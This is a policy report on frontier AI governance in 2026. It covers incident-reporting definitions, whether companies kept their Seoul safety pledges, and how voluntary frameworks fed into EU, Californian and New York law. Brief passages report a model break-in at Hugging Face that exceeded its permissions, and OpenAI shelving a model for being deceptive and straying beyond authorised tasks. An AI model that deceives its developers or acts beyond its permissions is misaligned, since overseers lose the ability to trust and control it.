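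The game also leaves out how a state would check what its rival was doing. Schwab and colleagues summarise an argument from the think tank Chatham House that several obstacles block meaningful global coordination, one being that private firms hold the data on what models can do. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed an international agency to harmonise and monitor national regimes. States without a certified regime could not import advanced chips. This would add an international penalty to the domestic ones, but it depended on the United States and its allies agreeing to use their control of the chip supply to enforce it.

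Events since then only partly fit the game. The EU, California and New York all passed rules for frontier developers without a matching promise from Beijing or the US federal government. Their payoff from acting alone was evidently higher than the zero in the table. Their rules also bind outside companies that do business there, so local developers aren't the only ones who must comply. If the payoff from acting alone were 2.5, requiring safeguards would be the better choice in the first version of the game whatever the rival did. A small country cannot count on a higher payoff, since a developer might leave its market.

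### Incompatible tests and reports

Governments can learn from accidents abroad only if they can compare records, but they currently count different things as incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions of an AI incident and finds that they differ most over near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but didn't.

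| Definition | Harm that counts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database (public archive) | Alleged harm to people, property or the environment | Yes |
| OECD (club of mostly rich countries) | Injury; disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of rights; harm to property, communities or the environment | No |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | No |
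| California and New York, "critical safety incident" | Death or injury from a stolen or altered model or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk | One kind: a model deceives its developer to escape its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and materially raises catastrophic risk |

OpenAI reported the July break-in at Hugging Face to the EU's AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. California's definition probably did not cover the break-in, since no deaths or injuries were reported and the damage was far from catastrophic. The same event could therefore appear in the EU's official records but not in those of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

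The definitions are also hard to use. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) argues that the European test is too vague, because a developer would have to work out which of many fundamental-rights obligations an event had breached. California's numerical thresholds for a catastrophe are clear, but so high that a breach causing documented psychological harm among 10,000 users would fall below them. As a compromise, the paper points to the EU's rules for digital failures at financial firms, which use several smaller thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption or €100,000 in losses.

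California and New York have shown that two governments can fix such a mismatch. New York's earlier bill tied safety incidents to its own thresholds of critical harm (100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage). The final version uses California's term and definition. Tanner and colleagues report that the two states coordinated on this, amid concern that different methods would make incident records impossible to compare. The laws still differ on fines and reporting deadlines.

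The two states aligned their rules without an international summit, which is evidence against the need for one. But they had advantages that the EU, the United States and China lack. They share a language and a legal tradition, they regulate most of the same companies, and New York was amending a law that had not yet taken effect. The same amendments also lowered New York's maximum fines, which shows that harmonising rules can weaken them.

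Separate rules also duplicate testing and certification. A company certified under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, may still have to prove separately that it meets the AI Act. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) found that companies can reuse much of the evidence, but that only European harmonised standards, once adopted, will create a legal presumption of compliance. Mutual recognition, in which one jurisdiction accepts tests or reports made under another's rules, would remove the need to prove compliance twice. For a large developer, the saving is probably small compared with the cost of training a model. Regulators would benefit more, because they could rely on each other's results instead of repeating the work.

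### States with no capacity of their own

Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions in this position, including the EU, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria. Each has to govern models built elsewhere "by companies it cannot license or tax". Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of all provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally required developers to evaluate their models.

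Some of these weaknesses are political choices that a government could correct at home. A parliament can make a reporting duty binding on its own, and Schwab and colleagues argue that states should close such domestic gaps before waiting for international agreement. A small state would find it harder to recruit specialists who can test a frontier model, or to persuade a foreign company to give them access. It also would not make sense for every country to try, because the same model is sold in many of them and one good evaluation could serve them all if the evaluators shared it.

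Poorer countries have made capacity-building a priority in international talks. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the UN's July 2026 meeting, governments were the only group to rank it first, while most others put safety first. The two aims overlap, since a regulator without technical staff cannot enforce a safety rule. There is disagreement about what such help should be for. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues discuss, thinks that middle powers have little hope of constraining frontier developers and should concentrate on how people and companies use AI within their borders. If he is right, these countries need inspectors for hospitals, banks and schools more than they need shared test results.

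### How prepared are governments to share information?

The World Internet Conference's study *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) gives some idea of how large the gaps are. It assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators across six dimensions: institutions, technical evaluation, verification, monitoring and response, accountability, and international coordination. For each indicator, it gave the country one of five grades based on the specific arrangements found in public documents. It describes the top two grades as "relatively stable arrangements".

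Only about a quarter of the countries, roughly six, reached those grades for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Fewer than 30%, so seven at most, reached them for exchanging information about risks across borders and holding joint exercises. The countries did better in two other areas: about two-thirds had stable arrangements for watching for risks, and more than half had them for taking part in international bodies and standards work. Governments in the sample were therefore more likely to attend international meetings than to have a working way of warning each other. The study is a snapshot, so it cannot show whether the meetings had helped, but attending them had clearly not been enough to give most of these countries a working warning system.

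The grading rules probably make the situation look somewhat worse than it is. To reach either of the top two grades for cross-border exchange, a country must have joined a multinational exercise with an AI scenario, so a government that regularly shares warnings but has never joined one gets a lower grade. For incident reporting, a country needs an official channel, a legal duty and a public record of a real case, so a new law that nobody has used yet does not qualify. The researchers also left out general cybersecurity rules that do not mention AI, although warnings about a break-in by an AI model might well be shared under those rules.

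The study's producers also have a point of view. The World Internet Conference is an organisation based in Beijing. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the programme behind the study. Chinese institutions supplied the writing group, and Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and some European organisations contributed. A year earlier, the same programme's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) argued for a global system centred on the United Nations, so a finding that countries coordinate badly supports its case. But the criteria are public, and other researchers can check them.

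The study has other limits, most of which it acknowledges. It used only public information available up to 31 August 2026, and it warns that failing to find a document does not prove that no arrangement exists. It selected countries partly because information about them was available, which may favour better-organised states. Thirteen of the 24 countries are high-income, and only three, Egypt, Ethiopia and India, are in the lowest income group. The study therefore reveals little about the states with the least capacity.

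### The case for leaving the rules separate

Companies might close some of these gaps without diplomacy. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules abroad. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) explains that companies that depend on the European market often adopt its rules even where they have no legal force. Governments may then adopt them too. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) describes how Guatemalan exporters that already had to meet the EU's AI rules would probably lobby for the same rules at home, so that their local competitors faced the same costs. If this happens widely, AI companies around the world will be following EU rules before summit delegates agree on the wording of their statements.

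Whether companies follow EU rules outside Europe depends on how easily they can divide their compliance by market. Schwab and colleagues set out two opposing arguments. One is that companies rebuilt their whole systems to meet EU data protection law and then had no reason to keep a weaker version elsewhere, whereas an AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and give full documentation only to Europeans, at little extra cost. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself, so making a different version for each market would cost more than using the European standard everywhere.

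Each argument holds for different duties. If a developer protects a model against theft to satisfy the AI Office, people in every country benefit, because a thief could use the stolen model anywhere. Removing dangerous knowledge during training also benefits people everywhere. Reports don't have this effect, because a company can send a full risk assessment to Brussels and nothing to Brasília. Output filters fall somewhere in between, since a developer can change them for each market fairly easily.

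The Brussels effect also doesn't influence companies that don't need the European market. A Chinese developer that serves only its home market has no reason to follow the Code, and an American one can delay its European launch while it sells elsewhere. The effect is also weak for models still in testing, as the arguments over the 2026 break-ins have shown. Finally, it depends on enforcement, which Leicht considers politically fragile against frontier developers.

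A second argument for separate rules is that they let governments experiment. The EU, California and China already supervise developers in quite different ways, and nobody yet knows which works best. A single global rule could have locked in a mistake everywhere. For example, the EU's lower computing threshold still covers many efficient models that the American threshold misses.

This argument is strongest when a failed experiment hurts mainly the country that tried it. It is much weaker for the containment of models under test, because one country's lax rule can lead to a break-in elsewhere. Countries also learn little from experiments if nobody can compare the results. Sidhu and colleagues argue that researchers can safely sort incidents into different sets of categories, because each set answers a different question, but that governments will eventually have to reconcile their legal definitions,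 which determine what companies must report. Until they do, a fall in reported incidents under one law could mean either that its safeguards work better or that it counts fewer events.

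## Have companies kept the safety pledges they made at the summits?

Companies have only partly kept the commitments they made in Seoul. Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a safety framework by early 2025, but most of the frameworks are too vague for outsiders to hold a company to them. By mid-2026, four leading developers had also weakened their promises to stop if a model became too dangerous. It is harder to tell whether companies follow their frameworks, because they make most of the relevant decisions in private.

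### What the companies promised in Seoul

The Seoul commitments, which AGORA reproduces in full, consist of an introduction and eight numbered clauses. Outsiders can check some of the promises by reading what a company publishes, but they would need information that only the company holds to check the others.

| Promise | Where | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework by the Paris summit | Introduction | Yes |
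| Announce later changes of approach and give reasons | Introduction | Yes |
| Assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Clause I | Partly; companies publish some results for released models |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk, with explanations and examples | Clause II | Yes |
| Explain which safeguards will keep risk below the thresholds | Clause III | The plan, yes; whether it works, only partly |
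| Set out what happens at a threshold, and do not develop or deploy a model whose risk stays above it | Clause IV | The written procedure, yes; obedience to it, rarely |
| Keep investing in the ability to do all this | Clause V | Hardly |
| Follow clauses I to V, and assign people and resources to them | Clause VI | Hardly |
| Report publicly on progress, and share more with trusted bodies such as the home government | Clause VII | The public part only |
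| Explain what role outsiders play in assessing risks and compliance | Clause VIII | Yes |

In Clause IV, the strictest of the commitments, companies promise to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" in extreme cases. The UK government highlighted this promise when it announced the commitments. But each company sets its own risk thresholds and estimates the remaining risk itself, so a company that sets a high threshold may never have to stop. Companies should take advice on thresholds from their home governments "as appropriate", but no government has a veto.

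Some other clauses are easy to satisfy. Under clause VII, a company can withhold commercially sensitive information if it decides that the harm of publishing outweighs the benefit to society. Companies commit in clause VIII to explain "how, if at all" outsiders are involved, so a company could comply by stating that it involves none.

The introduction also lists eight "current best practices", including attacking one's own models to find weaknesses, protecting them from theft and labelling AI-generated images. These match, one for one, the pledges that companies made to the White House in 2023. Nine of the sixteen original Seoul signatories had already made those pledges, so for them the new part of the Seoul commitments was the framework.

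### Which companies published a framework

Companies had until the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025, to fulfil the pledge. Nine days later The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the sixteen original signatories and found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of it. Six received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. Meta and xAI were among the ten although both had published documents, so the grades reflect both whether a company published a framework and how good it was.

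METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers only whether companies have published frameworks, and its scope includes the four companies that signed later. It lists twelve published frameworks, from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. An earlier copy of the list has the same twelve names, although xAI's framework was still a draft at the time.

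Six signatories had published no framework: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and all three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu). IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight as failing to honour the pledge.

The latest check is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI. The index uses evidence up to 3 June 2026 and covers seven of the twenty signatories. Two of the seven, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), still had no public framework sixteen months after the deadline. For the other thirteen signatories, METR's list is the best evidence available. The number of signatories with a published framework is therefore probably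 still twelve in late 2026, though a smaller company may have published one since.

Mistral, which came last in the index, told Axios that the index penalises open-source developers, whose customers decide how to deploy a model and which safety controls to add (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). This may be a fair complaint about some of the index's measures, but it does not explain why Mistral has not published a framework. The Seoul commitments make no exception for open models, and Meta's framework covers open releases. Mistral has signed the EU's Code of Practice, so it may have given the AI Office a framework in confidence, but in Seoul it promised to publish one.

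Some of the other companies have a better excuse, because the commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and a company that has fallen behind could argue that it no longer has such a model. Cohere and Naver published frameworks even though they are not among the leading developers.

### How specific are the frameworks?

Most frameworks rely on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls if-then commitments, in which a company decides beforehand how it will respond if tests show that a model has reached a certain capability. OpenAI's framework, for example, has a "High" threshold for models that could help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it deploys a model that reaches this threshold.

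In its December 2025 comparison of the twelve frameworks, METR found that nine contained capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. Only Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all three. So six of the twenty signatories had put the core of clauses II and IV in writing, though METR counted an element as present however loosely the company had worded it.

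In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the wording of companies' safety frameworks. Most of them work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. They grouped 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing risks, treating risks, and governance. Each framework received between 0% and 100% on each criterion, with firm promises scoring higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks and two others reviewed the scores.

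Of the twelve companies, Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many frameworks promise to keep "severe" risks at an "acceptable" level but give no number or scenario that an outsider could test them against.

The scores are low partly because companies were measured against aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. To allow for this, Stelling and colleagues also calculated the score of a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion, which was 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where companies could copy practices that banks and nuclear plants have long used, such as a risk committee or a senior risk officer, none of which requires new scientific knowledge.

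One score needs a caution. SaferAI helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework, which came third with 24%.

### Do companies follow their frameworks?

Stelling and colleagues took companies' safety frameworks at face value, so their scores don't measure whether companies follow the frameworks or are more careful than they promised. They did note a lapse at xAI, which had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests also exceeded the thresholds in xAI's draft framework. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds.

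Other evidence is more encouraging. Anthropic decided in 2026 that its Mythos model, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance, was too dangerous to release without tight restrictions. The Future of Life Institute recorded that Anthropic and Meta had put most of their frameworks into practice, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still doing so. The institute relied on Anthropic's own answer to a survey for its finding about that company. In the same survey, OpenAI said it had no written requirement to notify any outside body about serious incidents or dangerous capabilities.

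The most detailed study of what companies did covers the White House pledges. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored sixteen companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team resolved the disagreements. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

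Because the Seoul text repeats the same eight practices, these results are also some evidence of whether companies kept their summit pledges. The nine companies that had made both sets of pledges by May 2024 averaged 64%, which is better than the rest but leaves about a third of the indicators without public evidence.

The results varied greatly by subject. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also helps promote the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. On protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model), eleven companies scored zero and the average was 17%. The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but that cannot be right, because with eleven zeros and no score above 66.7%, the average could be at most about 21%.

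A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public proof, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security in detail. The most important Seoul promises are also hard to check from outside. Outsiders may never hear that a company abandoned a dangerous model during training, or that it crossed its own threshold and carried on. The absence of a proven breach of clause IV is therefore very weak evidence that companies have kept it.

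### How companies have rewritten their promises

The Seoul signatories are allowed to change their approach as the science develops, provided they announce and explain the change. Companies have often made such changes, and they haven't always explained why.

Stelling and colleagues tracked how xAI and Google DeepMind revised their safety frameworks in 2025. xAI dropped a commitment to have outside experts test its safeguards, and changed a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" to say only that it "may" do so. Google DeepMind removed a numerical example from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, replacing a reference to doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress with one to "historical rates". It also stopped naming the internal councils responsible for safety decisions. The researchers found no clear justification for these changes, which suggests that both companies broke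 the Seoul promise to explain themselves. This is one of the few promises that outsiders can easily see being broken.

By contrast, Anthropic explained at length why it revised its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3, published in February 2026, removed the company's commitment to pause even if no other company paused. Anthropic therefore kept its promise to be transparent but weakened its promise to stop.

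According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or cancelled promises to pause on their own. They and Anthropic are four of the six companies that had the core of clauses II and IV in writing in December 2025. Axios points out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns, so they may judge such changes harshly. But Anthropic's retreat, at least, is on the public record. The revisions have also extended the policies, with Google DeepMind's April 2026 version covering manipulation and models used inside the company, and Meta's covering loss of control.

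#### Exceptions for careless rivals

Several frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if competitors have weaker ones. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from 2025, allowed this on the grounds that Anthropic's model would then add little to the total risk. Google DeepMind's 2025 revision lets it consider how much risk a release would add compared with rival models. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allows lower safeguards after a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

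If anyone can already get help with a biological weapon from a rival's model, a single company can reasonably argue that withholding a model with the same abilities would protect few people. The evaluation by Stelling and colleagues cites a warning from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

If several companies reason this way, each can lower its safeguards in response to the others. For example, one developer might release a model with poor safeguards, and a second might lower its own to just above that level. A third could then cite two lax competitors instead of one. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the rival slows this process but doesn't prevent it, because a company can weaken its safeguards and still be slightly more protective than its rival.

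Whether such exceptions break the Seoul commitments is debatable. Clause IV contains no exception for rivals. But companies may consider "other relevant risk factors" when they set thresholds, and a company could argue that a rival's release is one of them. A common minimum standard would have closed this gap, but in Seoul the governments let each company write its own standard.

### Why did OpenAI shelve GPT-6.1 Astra?

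In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model on safety grounds. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

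OpenAI appears to have done what clause IV calls for, but probably not mainly because of the Seoul pledge. Jain referred to the company's own standards. OpenAI also had a framework before Seoul, so it didn't need the summit to give it a procedure for stopping a release. As of June 2026, the thresholds in that framework concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A tendency to deceive users is a different kind of fault, so the model may have failed standards other than the ones OpenAI published to meet the Seoul commitments.

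The law may have had more influence, since OpenAI by then faced possible penalties in both California and the EU. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, another model that exceeded its permissions would have attracted regulators' attention. OpenAI also had a commercial motive, because few businesses want to give an unreliable agent access to their systems.

Company policy is therefore the best-supported explanation, and the law and the July incident probably made the policy harder to ignore. The summit may have contributed indirectly by making it normal for developers to have such policies. In November, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

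### Would companies have published frameworks anyway?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had safety frameworks before the Seoul summit, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) describes the commitments made there as drawing inspiration from them. These three companies mostly pledged to do what they were already doing.

The other companies were further behind. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, an Effective Altruism Forum post written from memory at the time of the pledge, went through the clauses and concluded that only those three companies had thresholds or a plan for what to do when a model reached one. By this account, the policies that Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had published before Bletchley lacked the central elements of a framework, so the Seoul pledge required more of them than those policies suggest.

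Comparing companies by their position at the time of the summit gives a rough idea of the effect.

| Position in May 2024 | Companies | Published a framework by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in Seoul, already had a framework | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | 3 of 3 |
| Signed in Seoul, had none | Amazon, Cohere, G42, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu | 7 of 13 |
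| Signed later | 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax, NVIDIA | 2 of 4 |
| Never signed | Alibaba, DeepSeek | 0 of 2 |

The second row is the most informative because it shows that seven companies with no framework when they signed later published one. The timing suggests that the deadline mattered. More than half of the frameworks known by November 2025 had appeared that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and all twelve were out by early in the year. Companies preparing only for the EU's rules would have had little reason to publish months before those rules took effect in August.

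Still, the companies that signed may have been those most willing to publish frameworks anyway. The group that never signed has only two companies, both Chinese. Within China, signing seems to have made no difference, since the three Chinese signatories have no frameworks either. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu all signed a set of domestic safety commitments, published by a Chinese government research institute, which asks companies to define "realistic safety risk baselines". So they were under some pressure to make promises at home, whether or not they had signed the Seoul text.

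The nine companies that published safety frameworks after the Seoul summit also score lower in SaferAI's evaluation, averaging 16%, compared with 29% for the three that already had one. The summit probably persuaded several companies to publish a framework, or to publish it sooner, but there is much less evidence that it made them safer.

### What happened when the chemical industry tried pledges

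Other industries have tried voluntary pledges for longer. In 1989 the trade association of American chemical companies launched Responsible Care, a programme of environmental and safety codes. The industry wanted to restore public trust after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The association required its members to join the programme, but they faced no real penalty for ignoring the codes.

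Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members between 1987 and 1996, adjusting for how harmful each chemical was. Members tended to be dirtier than other companies in the same line of business. They did not improve faster than non-members after the programme began, and some evidence suggested that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that an industry has difficulty regulating itself without explicit sanctions, because companies can gain a better reputation from a pledge without keeping it.

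The chemical industry is an imperfect comparison for AI because journalists and researchers closely watch the few frontier AI developers, whereas a small chemical company could expect little attention. The AI companies that scored best on the White House pledges were among the first to make them, so there is no evidence that the worst performers rushed to sign.

A more worrying difference is that researchers have nothing like emissions data to show how dangerous AI companies' models are or how well their safeguards work. King and Lenox could compare members of the programme with non-members because American law required both to report their plants' toxic emissions. If the Seoul commitments were failing in the same way, it would be harder to notice.

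### The milder pledges made in New Delhi

The two pledges companies made in New Delhi, on usage data and on testing across languages and cultures, commit them to much less. Neither includes a risk threshold or would require a company to delay a release, whatever it found.

The pledge on usage probably adds little for the leading companies. In 2025, before the summit, Anthropic and OpenAI had both published large studies of how people use their chatbots. The language pledge may be more useful. Test data for a language with few speakers costs money to produce but helps every developer, so no single company has much reason to pay for it. A joint effort could solve that problem. Tests using this data could also reveal safeguards that work in English but fail in other languages.

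The two New Delhi pledges are easier to keep than the Seoul commitments, and easier to check, because it is clear whether the studies and test data have been published. But they don't replace the Seoul commitments, because a company could keep both pledges and still have no plan for a dangerous model.

### How could governments track the pledges?

Nonprofits and university researchers have done most of the published tracking so far. Wang and colleagues think governments should build tracking into the pledges themselves. They recommend that each commitment state its goal and what would count as proof, and apply only to companies for which it makes sense. Six months after signing, for example, each company could publish a report on what it had done for each commitment. The company should also explain in the report what it changed because of the pledge, which is missing from every study of the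 Seoul commitments.

Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies publish a log of changes, with reasons, whenever they revise a framework. This would take almost no work, and the Seoul signatories have already promised most of it. A summit host could publish the logs and reports side by side and list any companies that sent nothing.

One objection to openness is that a detailed account of how a company protects its model weights would help anyone who wanted to steal them. But Wang and colleagues found that at least one company had disclosed something on each of their security indicators, so the others could probably say more than they do. Companies could give the sensitive details to a government body in confidence, though the public would then have to trust that body's judgement.

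Tracking could also lead companies to make weaker promises. It is easier to tell when a company has broken a precise commitment than a vague one, and in California breaking it can now lead to a fine. A cautious lawyer would advise a company to write "may" instead of "will". Scoring systems that reward firm language, such as SaferAI's, encourage firmer commitments, but a company may worry less about a bad score from a nonprofit than about a lawsuit.

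The scores are open to dispute. SaferAI placed Meta just above Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, while another tracker, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI graded only the frameworks, but AI Lab Watch also looked at research and other safety work. A government that published a single ranking would have to defend its choices about what to grade. A record of which promises each company had kept would be easier to defend, at least for promises that outsiders can check.

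Checking the other pledges requires someone independent with access to the company's internal information. G42 promises an annual external audit of whether it follows its framework. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised a review about once a year of whether it had followed its procedures, but not of whether the results were safe. None of the twelve companies had promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

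## Do voluntary pledges lead to binding rules, or delay them?

Pledges have helped to shape binding rules in the EU, California and New York. The rules in all three places use the written safety framework with risk thresholds, an idea that AI companies developed and then endorsed at the Seoul summit. Legislators would probably have adopted it without the summit. Britain and the US federal government still rely mainly on voluntary cooperation, but the reasons they give for not legislating have more to do with competition, access to models and American politics than with pledges.

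Supporters of voluntary pledges argue that they let companies try out a practice before it becomes compulsory. By the time legislators act, the practice has a name and worked examples, and the companies that follow it have less reason to oppose a law. Critics reply that pledges reduce the pressure for a law, because ministers can cite them as proof of action and companies can argue that legislation would only duplicate them. The companies that made pledges to the White House in July 2023 said they intended to keep them until regulations on the same issues came into force.

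### How company policies became law

Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, six weeks before the Bletchley summit. It sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and committed the company to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards. OpenAI's draft followed in December and graded risks from low to critical. OpenAI would not deploy a model still rated "high" after safeguards, and would stop developing one still rated "critical". Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit.

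The Seoul commitments turned these policies into a general template, which sixteen companies accepted. Three of them had already designed policies with this structure. The sixteen companies promised not to "develop or deploy" a model whose risk stays too high, and OpenAI's draft likewise limits both development and deployment.

Negotiators agreed on the EU's main legal duties in December 2023, before the Seoul summit: developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. EU governments gave the AI Act final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day that the companies made their pledges in Seoul. But the Act left the details to a Code of Practice, which experts began drafting that autumn, and the Code introduced the safety framework.

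The Act required the drafting process to take "international approaches" into account, and the Seoul commitments were an obvious one. The two efforts also shared some people. Yoshua Bengio, who led the scientific report that governments backed at Bletchley, chaired one of the Code's working groups, and Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote *From Turing to Tomorrow*, was vice-chair of another. This overlap makes it likely that the Seoul commitments influenced the Code, but it does not show which clauses came from them.

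California's first attempt at a law also predates the summit. In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required large developers to write a "safety and security protocol", be able to shut down their models, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Wiener argued that the bill only required companies to do the testing they had repeatedly promised. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

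Wiener's second bill, SB 53, dropped the shutdown requirement and focused on disclosure. Its opening findings give the clearest account by any of these legislators of what they drew on. According to them, major developers had voluntarily published frameworks, and this had become an industry best practice, but not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. The legislature therefore required large developers to publish one.

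The first version of the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, used SB 1047's term "safety and security protocol" and prohibited developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version adopted California's vocabulary and dropped the prohibition.

| | Seoul commitments | EU Code of Practice | California and New York (final versions) |
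|---|---|---|---|
| **Name of the document** | Safety framework | Safety and Security Framework | Frontier AI framework |
| **Thresholds** | Levels at which severe risk would be "intolerable" unless reduced | Measurable risk tiers, with criteria for accepting the remaining risk | Levels at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk |
| **Publication** | Public, with exceptions for sensitive details | Full text to the AI Office; public summary where needed | Public, with redactions |
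| **If the risk stays too high** | Do not develop or deploy | Do not proceed until the risk is acceptable | No general ban; explain how risk reviews inform the decision to deploy |
| **Incident reports to government** | Not mentioned | Required | Required |

The laws' wording is closest to the Seoul commitments on frameworks and thresholds. Each company still sets its own thresholds, as it did under the 2023 policies. The incident reporting rules must have come from somewhere else, since the Seoul commitments don't include any. New York's 72-hour deadline, for example, matches the one in California's SB 1047.

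The computing threshold in the two state laws also has a different origin. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used 10^26 operations, and by September 2024 Belfield described that figure as a standard for extra scrutiny. Neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the Seoul commitments contain a computing threshold.

### Was Seoul a necessary link?

The Seoul summit was probably not necessary for any of these laws. California legislators could read Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks without it, and Wiener had introduced a bill before the summit. The Code's drafters had those frameworks too, and the Act already required risk assessment.

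The Seoul summit probably made the laws easier to pass. In 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, up from two in early 2024, so California's legislators could more credibly call frameworks an industry practice. Some of the companies probably published when they did because of the Seoul deadline. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because it would formalise what Anthropic and many other frontier developers already did. The company also warned that without a legal requirement, competition could lead developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

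South Korea, which co-hosted the summit, passed its AI Basic Act seven months later, with safety duties for models above a computing threshold. South Korean legislators had been working on AI bills for years, so the timing alone doesn't show that the summit led to the act.

When laws build on company practice, voluntary pledges may help them pass but also limit how much they require. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act went well beyond what companies had put into practice, and neither took effect in that form. The versions that survived were closer to what leading companies already did. The Seoul commitments were stricter than the final American laws in one respect, because they included a promise not to deploy.

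### China's version of the commitments

In December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, the AI Industry Alliance of China published its AI Safety Commitments. Seventeen Chinese companies signed at first, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu. METR lists an article from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, on how these pledges mirror the Seoul commitments.

The Chinese and Seoul texts are similar on testing and organisation. The Chinese signatories promised to attack their own models to find serious dangers, assign staff to safety, protect data and infrastructure, and be open about what their models can and cannot do. They also agreed to define "risk baselines", which resemble the Seoul thresholds. But unlike the Seoul text, the Chinese text sets no deadline for publishing a framework and does not include a promise not to deploy a model whose risk stays too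 high.

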